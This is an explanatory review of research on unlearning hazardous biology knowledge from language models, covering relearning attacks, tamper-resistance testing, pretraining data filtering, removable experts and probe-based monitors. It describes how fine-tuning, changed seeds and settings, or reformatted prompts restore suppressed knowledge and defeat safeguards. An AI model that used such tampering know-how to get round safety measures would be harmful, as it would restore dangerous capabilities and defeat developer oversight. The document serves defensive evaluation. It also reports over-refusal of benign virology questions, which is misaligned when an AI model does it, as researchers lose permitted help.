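In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the held-out-facts test on newer methods. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B on a filtered version of WMDP-Bio. MLP Breaking trains the MLPs to produce outputs at right angles to their original ones on the forget set. CIR and MCU are additions to it.

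| Method | Held-out score after unlearning | After fine-tuning on other facts | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

With both additions, the score after fine-tuning is close to chance and the MMLU score has hardly changed. This is much better evidence that the knowledge was removed than any result for RMU.

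Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by where unlearning changes the activations. A few directions account for most of the variation in a model's activations on the forget set, and ordinary unlearning mostly moves activations along these. Relearning reverses the same directions first. In their simplified theory, the share of the change that relearning undoes along a direction is about

1 − exp(−cσ²t)

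where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, t is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. If cσ²t = 3, relearning undoes 95% of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it undoes only 3% in the same number of steps.

CIR therefore removes the high-variance directions from each weight update, and MCU removes them from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. MCU also removes the direction of the average activation. When Xiao and colleagues skipped this last step, the score after fine-tuning rose to 35.4%, worse than with CIR alone.

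A probe direction computed as the difference between mean activations on hazardous and harmless texts represents, by construction, something that hazardous texts have in common. Changes to shared features seem to be the easiest to reverse, so fine-tuning probably undoes unlearning fastest when the method works by pushing activations along such a direction.

Most of the improvement comes from CIR, which cut the score after fine-tuning from 58.8% to 29.7%. The further drop to 26.4% with MCU could be due to chance, because even with 157 held-out questions, as in Deeb and Roger's test, each score would have a standard error of about 3.5 points.

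*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) took models unlearned with several well-known methods and fine-tuned them on WMDP-Bio questions that were not in the final test. None of the methods prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough learning rates (the size of each training step).

Some unlearning methods only slow the return of hazardous knowledge. Das and Roy unlearned Qwen3-8B with LOCUS and, for comparison, with gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget set badly. They then fine-tuned each model on 100 WMDP-Bio examples. After 25 steps, the LOCUS model had risen from 37.8% to 44.5%, and the gradient ascent model from 38.9% to 61.0%. After 100 steps, they scored 58.4% and 64.5%, against 64.8% for the original model. The LOCUS model had therefore regained about a quarter of its lost score by step 25 and three-quarters by step 100.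 Someone who has the weights could run the extra steps with little effort.

### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on text that has nothing to do with biology is unlikely to reteach a model hazardous knowledge, but it can still bring that knowledge back. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on Wikitext. The models unlearned with existing methods, including RMU, returned to their WMDP-Bio scores from before unlearning. Wikitext was RMU's retain set, so text meant to protect the model's other abilities was enough to undo the unlearning. The paper's own method, K-FADE, was the most resistant to fine-tuning on Wikitext, but it did not withstand fine-tuning on documents related to the forgotten subject.

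One explanation comes from much smaller networks that learn logical clauses. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) erased one clause from such a network and then fine-tuned the network on others. The erased clause could return, and almost all of the relevant change in the weights ran back along the direction of the original erasure. Fine-tuning had mostly reversed the erasure rather than produced a new way to represent the clause. It is uncertain whether large language models behave the same way.

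By contrast, *Beyond Forgetting* found that fine-tuning on a few samples from the forget set, or on related ones, fully restored the knowledge, but fine-tuning on unrelated samples did not. That failure is hard to generalise from, because another unrelated dataset or a longer run might succeed. But it suggests that whether the knowledge returns depends on the unlearning method and on how much the fine-tuning changes the model.

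In the same paper, fine-tuning on forgotten biology text also restored knowledge of cybersecurity, and fine-tuning on forgotten cybersecurity text restored knowledge of biology. Biology papers don't teach computer security, so that knowledge must have still been in the weights. The result also suggests that unlearning had suppressed both subjects through a shared mechanism, which fine-tuning on either one could undo. The researchers had trained some of the unlearned models along a linear probe's direction, and the choice of direction made no difference to whether the models were vulnerable to fine-tuning.

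### Six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B

A small 2026 experiment compared six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other groups had published. The author fine-tuned each one on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and measured WMDP-Bio and MMLU before and after. The author also fine-tuned the original model in the same way as a control.

RMU, NPO and GradDiff are familiar methods. IDK-AP trains a model to say that it doesn't know. ILU is an addition meant to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio, and the last column shows how much of the lost score returned.

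| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | Lost score regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 → 69.5 | 62.5 → 59.2 | 92% |
| RMU + ILU | 34.0 → 57.8 | 65.3 → 59.4 | 61% |
| NPO | 26.8 → 49.3 | 54.6 → 52.8 | 48% |
| NPO + ILU | 27.2 → 44.3 | 54.7 → 57.1 | 37% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 → 40.4 | 47.3 → 41.1 | 14% |
| GradDiff | 26.4 → 54.1 | 24.9 → 54.7 | 59% |

The RMU result is the clearest. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems restored nearly all of the model's lost score on hazardous knowledge, while its general knowledge fell slightly. So neither an overall improvement nor reteaching of the hazardous material can explain the rise.

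GradDiff is different because the model's MMLU score also rose, by about 30 points. Before fine-tuning, the model was guessing on every subject, so its low WMDP-Bio score reflected general damage rather than selective forgetting. Fine-tuning seems to have repaired the model. The mathematics problems can't have taught it biology, so much of the knowledge it needed to score 54.1% was presumably already in the weights, but the rise doesn't show how well GradDiff had targeted that knowledge.

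IDK-AP looks the most resistant, but damage to the model could be keeping its WMDP-Bio score down. Its MMLU score was already 15 points below RMU's before fine-tuning and then fell further. Its final WMDP-Bio score of 40.4% is also weak evidence that any biology came back, because Farrell and colleagues got 42% by always picking the longest option. The 44.3% for NPO with ILU is weak evidence too. Both NPO models wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, and the author attributes the rise in the NPO with ILU score to a change in which letter the model favoured.

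### Regained answers with poor reasoning

Editing the models' activations without changing their weights also restored part of the score for some of the six. In these tests, the author had the models write out their reasoning on questions where a wrong answer had become right, to check whether the regained answers were sound.

For the RMU model, the reasoning supported the correct answer in 40% of the sampled cases. In 23%, the model picked the right option but its reasoning did not support the choice, and in 37% the reasoning contradicted the choice or made no sense. With ILU added, the reasoning was sound in 47%.

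An unlearned model may reason badly even about things it knows, so these figures are best compared with the two models' reasoning on questions they had answered correctly all along. That reasoning was sound in 63% and 60% of cases. The reasoning behind the regained answers was worse, but much of the poor reasoning seems to be a lasting effect of unlearning, since only about 7% of the original Llama model's answers contained contradictory reasoning.

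The author notes that the samples were small. A smaller check on the models fine-tuned on mathematics showed a similar pattern, but the author knew which model had written each answer. If the 40% figure applies to the fine-tuned RMU model, sound reasoning would support about 17 of the 41 points it regained. That is still far more than it could have learned from mathematics problems, but multiple-choice scores would overstate how much usable knowledge had returned.

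### What fine-tuning does to a probe's direction

Steering at run time doesn't need a relearning test. It leaves the weights untouched, so it protects only while the developer runs the model.

Developers who keep their weights private still regularly update their models, and some let customers fine-tune them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, published in October 2026, measured how such changes affect a direction, calculated in each model as the difference of means between unsafe and safe requests. It compared four base models with two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on text from the larger DeepSeek-R1. The direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees from base model to successor.

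Suppose the developer goes on ablating the old direction r after a rotation of 35 degrees. The new direction n has a part along r and a part along some direction q at right angles to it:

n = cos(35°) r + sin(35°) q ≈ 0.82r + 0.57q

Ablation deletes the first part and leaves the second, so about 57% of the new direction's length remains. If the average unsafe and safe requests were 6 apart along n, they are still 3.4 apart along q. By the theorem behind LEACE, a new linear probe can use any such difference between the means. After a rotation of 17 degrees, 29% of the length remains. (The paper measured the angles after rescaling each coordinate of the activations, so the percentages apply to the rescaled activations.)

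Reading the direction is much easier than deleting it. The old probe's AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors, because reading requires only the part of the new direction that still lies along the old one. An old probe can therefore remain useful as a monitor or gate when it's no longer good enough for ablation.

The directions in this study concern harmful requests, not knowledge of biological weapons. But 38 control directions, built from unrelated labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models, so a direction for knowledge of biological weapons would probably rotate too.

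The probes also raised many false alarms. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. On the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A gate for hazardous biology that behaved this way would often disrupt answers to students and vaccine researchers, whose questions share vocabulary with dangerous ones.

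Changing the threshold isn't a simple fix. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in the training collection caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts in another collection. A developer would have to recalibrate the gate on the kinds of prompts that users send.

Developers who control the weights can at least repeat their unlearning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests adding the same change to the weights again after each round of fine-tuning, which takes little compute. The equivalent for steering or ablation would be to fit a new direction to each new version of the model. Neither approach helps once the weights are public.

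### What a fair test has to vary and report

Claims that a method survives fine-tuning have often depended on details of the test. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined such claims for two methods, RepNoise and TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance). TAR first unlearns hazardous knowledge in a way similar to RMU, then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning to make the knowledge harder to restore.

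Changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the training examples, could change the result. TAR's developers had reported that two of their fine-tuning tests failed to raise its WMDP-Bio score above guessing and that a third raised it to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each test five times with the developers' own code, varying only the seed. In all three tests, the best run scored above 60%, close to the score before unlearning. The developers' figures were within the range of these runs, so they were real results that happened to be favourable.

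Results also varied with the training software and small changes in settings. TAR seems to work partly by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable, which can ruin the model before it relearns anything. Such protection depends on how someone fine-tunes the model, and is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

The choice of fine-tuning text matters just as much. Fine-tuning a TAR model on TAR's own retain set restored most of its WMDP-Bio score. Fine-tuning a RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its tendency to answer harmful questions. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found on TOFU that a model can seem robust when fine-tuned on retained text alone, yet recover most of the forgotten content when the fine-tuning data also includes text from the forget set. Unlearning therefore has to withstand fine-tuning both with and without forget-set text. *Not All Change Is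 Damage* (2026) reports the encouraging result that an extra training stage after RMU reduced the return of WMDP knowledge, whether the model was fine-tuned on the target material or on ordinary instructions.

Sometimes the knowledge is visible without fine-tuning. The first version of TAR scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full replies, it scored above 45%. A later version no longer had this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions, a problem that testing only for hazardous knowledge would have missed.

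Averages can also hide a failure. TAR's developers reported the mean over 28 fine-tuning tests, 20 of which were variations on one approach. Another kind of fine-tuning largely defeated TAR but made up only 2 of the 28 tests. If 26 tests left a model at 25% and two brought it to 60%, the mean would be 27.5%, which would look like success. Someone trying to restore the knowledge needs only one method that works, so Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case.

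Developers could make a limited claim about an unlearning method, for example that knowledge does not return after ordinary fine-tuning by customers, as long as they state the limits and test thoroughly within them. Burglary ratings for safes are limited in a similar way. They certify that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

Some of this testing is becoming standard. Hossain, Kowal and Tseng (2026) provide a common set of tests in *TamperBench*, which covers nine kinds of tampering and searches for the most effective settings for each combination of model and method. They applied it to 21 open models, and the defences they tested largely failed.

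No published study seems to have tested a probe-guided unlearning method on hazardous biology to this standard. Such a test would hold out independent facts, fine-tune the unlearned model on both related and unrelated text with many settings and seeds, and give the original model the same fine-tuning. It would report the highest WMDP-Bio score reached, MMLU scores before and after, and a sample of written answers. Comparison with a model trained without the hazardous texts, like the filtered ones in *Deep Ignorance*, would show how much of any regained score came from new learning.

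## Keeping hazardous knowledge out during training

To check whether unlearning has removed knowledge, researchers need to compare the unlearned model with one that never had that knowledge. They can make one by filtering hazardous texts out of the training data. Testing this model also shows what probe accuracy and multiple-choice scores to expect when a model has little hazardous knowledge.

### Filtering the training text

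For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models differed only in how the researchers had filtered the training data.

The filter worked in two steps. The first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, which a language model had drawn from WMDP's biology forget set. In the second, a small classifier labeled each flagged document as hazardous or ordinary biology. The strong filter skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter added the classifier in the final stage, which lowered the share deleted there to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation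 used for training.

The researchers also made WMDP-Bio harder to answer using shortcuts. They found that always picking the longest option scored 46%, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. In another version, with 1,076 questions, the model is given each answer separately, and the one it assigns the highest probability counts as its choice. Guessing scores about 25% on both versions.

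| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

The general average covers MMLU and three tests of reading and common sense. The weak filter barely lowered the MMLU score, but it cut the model's margin over guessing by half on the multiple-choice version of the hazardous-knowledge test and by 84% on the other version.

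The filtered models still scored 34% to 35% on multiple choice, about six standard errors or more above the 25% expected from guessing. Some hazardous documents may have slipped past the filter, and general biology knowledge or leftover clues in the options may also have helped. Whatever the cause, the right target for unlearning here is somewhat above 25%. These models were weak for their size, and a model that knew more general biology would probably score higher even without training on the papers.

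Multiple-choice scores can also rise without any new knowledge. When the researchers altered the filtered models' activations in a way optimised on other questions, scores rose on the multiple-choice version but not on the version with separate ratings. Adding documents with deliberately false biology to the training data also often raised the filtered models' scores. Models can't learn correct facts from false documents, so they had probably become better at using clues in the test.

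*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic that covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. Filtering cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and preserved the model's useful abilities.

### What it costs to teach a filtered model

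*Deep Ignorance* tested how long the ignorance lasts by fine-tuning its models on the WMDP forget set of 24,453 papers, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Every model's score rose, but the filtered models still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered model had before fine-tuning.

For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking, an unlearning method related to RMU, to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its activations on hazardous text are at right angles to the original ones. After a little fine-tuning, the circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's score. Fine-tuning on Wikitext also undid circuit breaking, as it had undone RMU, but it didn't raise the filtered models' scores.

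This comparison comes close to directly measuring the difference between suppression and removal. The filtered models show roughly how much training it takes to teach the material. The circuit-breaking model regained it with far less, so circuit breaking had only suppressed it.

The University of Oxford's press release *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* (2025) describes filtering as over ten times more effective than earlier methods. That figure refers to how much fine-tuning the models resisted, not to a tenfold drop in the risk of misuse. The researchers say that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not very much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run many more. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

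Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers in the forget set. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking did block this, so the two methods complement each other, although no combination withstood every test.

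### Probes on a genome model that never saw the viruses

The best evidence on what probes find in a model that never learned the hazardous material comes from models of biological sequences. Unlike language models, these learn from DNA or proteins and can't answer questions in words.

Evo 2 is a genome model with openly available weights. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, out of its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested the 7-billion-parameter version with a set of evaluations called BioRiskEval. They trained linear probes to predict a number instead of a class by minimising the average squared error.

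One probe predicted how mutations affect viral proteins, as measured in laboratory experiments, and another predicted how virulent influenza strains are in mice. The scores are correlations between predicted and measured values, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

As a control, Wei and colleagues trained the same probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with the same number of layers and activation size as Evo 2 but not built to model DNA. They report Evo 2's lead over Llama as a percentage, and the Llama scores below are calculated from it.

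| Task | Training examples | Test examples | Evo 2 | Llama control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations | 5,600 | 148,505 | 0.159 | about 0.10 |
| Virulence | 37 | 332 | 0.46 | about 0.26 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 probably acquired harmful knowledge during training despite the filter. The control supports a weaker claim, that Evo 2's activations contain more useful information about these sequences than a language model's do. Evo 2 trained on many other genomes, and much of what it learned about genes in general should apply to viruses too. The probe then learns to use those features from its own labelled examples, just as probes recognised a class of picture in image models that had never trained on that class.

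Another result fits this explanation. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on viral sequences raised the model's score without a probe from 0.034 to 0.164, so the model had learned a lot about viruses, but the probe's score on mutations hardly changed. If the probe's score had depended on the model's knowledge of these viruses, it should have risen as the model learned more.

Wei and colleagues also point out that the probe's 0.159 is comparable to the score of ESM-2, a protein model trained without such a filter. But the probe was trained on 5,600 labelled mutations and ESM-2 on none. To find out how much the filter removed, they would have had to train a probe on ESM-2 as well.

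The virulence result is the less certain of the two because 37 examples are very few for a probe with thousands of weights. Influenza strains are also closely related, so the probe may partly have recognised relatives of the strains it trained on. Scale AI, which took part in the research, describes Evo 2's predictive abilities as too modest and unreliable to be easily weaponised today.

### The same protein model with and without viruses

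In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other organisations made the missing comparison by training protein models both with and without viral proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they used the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

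In the largest models, filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it almost unchanged for other proteins. This reduction was greater in larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

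But the effect varied between virus families. One family accounted for about three quarters of the largest model's decline at predicting viral sequences, and the filter made almost no difference on mutations for some other families. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each setting, so chance may explain some of the variation.

They also trained linear probes to predict which parts of a folded protein touch each other. These probes read the model's attention weights, which determine how much information moves between positions, instead of its activations. In the largest model, filtering lowered the probe's precision on viral proteins by only 2.8 percentage points. Viral proteins fold according to the same physics as other proteins, so a model can still learn most of what this probe uses by training on other proteins. A developer who relied on this probe alone would think the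 filter had barely worked.

Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored the performance lost to filtering at every model size, for less than $80 of computing even in the largest model. But the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* never caught up. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the protein models trained on more than four times as many tokens, though the comparison is rough because each of their tokens is one amino acid. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one of the *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuning runs would cost only about $50. The bigger difference may be access to data, since most of the relevant protein sequences are already public.

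Their experiments also show that relearning tests can mislead. When they fine-tuned the largest filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins only, its average score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The model's earlier training data contained no viral proteins, so the rise can't have come from hidden knowledge of them. The unfiltered model improved too and stayed 0.091 ahead. A rise after fine-tuning on other material is therefore good evidence of suppression only if it is larger than the rise in a model that never had the knowledge.

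### Moving the knowledge into removable experts

Filtering requires training a model from scratch and produces one model that nobody can use for legitimate work on dangerous pathogens. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, October 2026) presents REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), which starts from a finished model and produces two versions, one with the hazardous knowledge and one without.

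REX works on mixture-of-experts models. In these, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, in place of a single large one. A router gives every expert a score for the current token, and only the highest-scoring experts process it (eight, in the models tested). Each score is the dot product of the activation with a vector of weights for that expert:

score of expert i = wᵢ·h

The router therefore works much like a set of linear probes, except that its readings decide where a token goes. REX uses this to separate the knowledge:

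1. In each layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text uses most in excess of general text, and add a copy of each. An expert that processes 30% of hazardous tokens and 5% of general ones has an excess of 25 points. One that processes 40% and 38% has an excess of only 2, so it is probably useful for everything.
2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, and general text changes only the old ones, with the new ones switched off. The router learns from both, and extra penalties teach it to send hazardous tokens to the new experts.
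3. Delete the new experts, then apply a light version of RMU to what is left.

The researchers compared REX with nine unlearning methods, including RMU, NPO, SimNPO and gradient ascent, on three models. Several of these methods badly damaged the models. The table shows results for REX and RMU. The arrows show how the WMDP-Bio score changed after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material removed. The MMLU column compares the original model's score with its score after REX but before fine-tuning.

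| Model | Original WMDP-Bio | RMU | REX | MMLU, original and REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2 | 44.1 → 78.3 | 32.4 → 42.8 | 82.4, 77.2 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 37.4 → 82.0 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 85.0, 81.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9 | 29.2 → 60.8 | 33.6 → 41.3 | 74.3, 68.7 |

Before fine-tuning, REX had the lowest WMDP-Bio score of all usable methods on Qwen and Intern-S2, while RMU and gradient difference scored lower on Gemma. After fine-tuning, REX had the lowest score on all three models, by at least 19 points. Before fine-tuning, REX damaged general knowledge more than RMU did on all three models. It lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 5.2 points compared with the original model. The change of less than three points given in the abstract is the difference between the REX model with and without its new experts.

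The new experts hold much of the knowledge. Putting them back into the finished Qwen model raised its WMDP-Bio score from 32.4% to 80.8%. As a control, the researchers also deleted the same number of randomly chosen old experts from Intern-S2, and the score stayed at about 79%.

Deleting the new experts from Intern-S2 lowered the score only from 79.4% to 64.3%. RMU accounts for the rest of the fall to 29.6%, which is about 70% of the total drop. Since RMU mostly suppresses knowledge, this may explain why Intern-S2 regained so much of it after fine-tuning.

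The fine-tuning comparison also favours REX because the researchers put the new experts back before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards. Those experts could therefore absorb any hazardous knowledge that returned. A developer can do this before releasing a model, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the new experts, so any relearning would happen in the remaining weights. The comparison is therefore better evidence about a developer's own updates than about tampering after release.

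### The case for keeping the knowledge

Some researchers think that removing the knowledge is the wrong aim for models that stay on a company's servers. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) argues that a model can refuse hazardous questions more precisely if it has the knowledge needed to answer them. Without that knowledge, the model can't tell what a question is asking for and has to rely on the question's vocabulary, which is also used in ordinary virology.

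Lee and colleagues' method, Token Inoculation, adds a special marker to the model's vocabulary and places it before hazardous sentences during further training. The model learns to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse them otherwise. The company never supplies the marker to the public model. To decide which sentences to mark, they compute the difference of means between the embeddings of sentences about manipulating organisms and those of clinical sentences. They mark sentences whose embeddings lie far enough along this direction. A separate text encoder computes the embeddings, so the direction does not come from the language model itself.

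The table gives percentage results for Qwen2.5-14B on questions without answer options. Another language model judged the answers. An answer counts as "actionable" if at least one of three such judges found details like procedures or quantities in it.

| Method | WMDP-Bio, correct | WMDP-Bio, refused | WMDP-Bio, actionable | Virology, correct | Virology, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.7 | 0.5 | 45.0 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
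| Token Inoculation | 5.3 | 87.9 | 6.9 | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| Refusal training only | 2.0 | 94.7 | 3.5 | 21.7 | 48.2 |
| RMU | 8.4 | 0.4 | 13.8 | 24.7 | 0.0 |

Token Inoculation refused far fewer virology questions than refusal training did, though it still refused nearly a third of them. It also answered more of them correctly than RMU did, but the lead of about five points could be due to chance, since the test had 166 questions and each method was run once. RMU almost never refuses. It gives wrong answers instead, and some of these contain actionable details, although wrong details are presumably less useful to someone trying to cause harm.

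Lee and colleagues measure how well a model's refusals distinguish between the two kinds of question:

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on benign questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

With the virology questions as the benign set, the table gives 1 − 30.1/87.9 = 0.66 for Token Inoculation and 1 − 48.2/94.7 = 0.49 for refusal training.

One experiment tested whether knowledge causes selectivity by varying the share of correct answers in the hazardous training questions from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge were also more selective, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This is moderate evidence, because training on wrong answers may harm a model in ways other than reducing its knowledge. A cleaner test would be to give the filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models the same refusal training and count how often each refuses ordinary virology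 questions.

*Deep Ignorance* discusses earlier studies in which models trained on some toxic text were easier to make safe than models trained without it. Its explanation is that toxicity is a tendency, which a model can show without precise knowledge, while scientific facts come from a small number of documents. So exposure to toxic language might help a model recognise and avoid it, but filtering might still be the best way to keep a model from knowing a particular fact.

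Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who holds the weights. Lee and colleagues assume that the company keeps them, and say that their method alone doesn't protect a model whose weights are public. The model still contains the hazardous knowledge, and their training deliberately strengthens its ability to express it.

### Harmful and benign uses of the same concept

Lee and colleagues object that unlearning damages related benign knowledge. Kale and Harris (2026) tested this in *ConceptGuard* with 2,583 pairs of texts on 68 concepts that have both harmful and benign uses. Both texts in a pair involve the same concept, so a method can't succeed just by separating technical papers from Wikipedia. Most of the concepts are outside biology, and the most common are cybersecurity, social engineering and disinformation.

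Kale and Harris fine-tuned four models on both halves of each pair, then tried to make them unlearn the harmful half with four methods, including RMU and SimNPO. They define contextual separation as the average helpfulness of a model's answers to benign questions minus the average harmfulness of its answers to harmful ones, so a model can't score well by refusing everything or by answering everything.

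All the methods made the models less likely to reproduce harmful text, but separation between harmful and benign knowledge stayed well below that of a model trained only on the benign half. In the smallest model, for example, gradient ascent cut overlap with the harmful reference answers from 0.68 to 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also cut overlap with the benign answers from 0.70 to 0.09, even though it trained on the benign texts to preserve that knowledge. The model had scored 0.18 on the benign questions before learning either half, so unlearning erased everything it had gained on them.

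Separation depended more on the concept and the model than on the unlearning method, so a method that separates harmful from benign uses of cybersecurity may not do the same for virology. These models had learned the texts through recent fine-tuning, so knowledge from their original training may behave differently.

### What developers report

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that 95% of the frontier language models it examined have some documented safeguard, and that their developers rely heavily on filtering while the model is in use. Only 1.4% of the other biological AI models have documented safeguards. The developers of these few models seldom filter during use, and more often filter the training data or add safety training afterwards.

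By August 2025, several frontier developers had also mentioned filtering their training data for safety reasons, but according to *Deep Ignorance*, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they tested the effect. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published their work the same month, but it describes an experiment, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic filters the data for the models it sells.

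The clearest public case of a developer using probes is still Google DeepMind's monitoring of Gemini for cyberattack requests. No frontier developer seems to have reported using probes to remove hazardous biological knowledge from a model. A company that keeps its weights private has less reason to remove such knowledge, because a monitor can block dangerous requests while leaving the model with the virology that vaccine researchers need.
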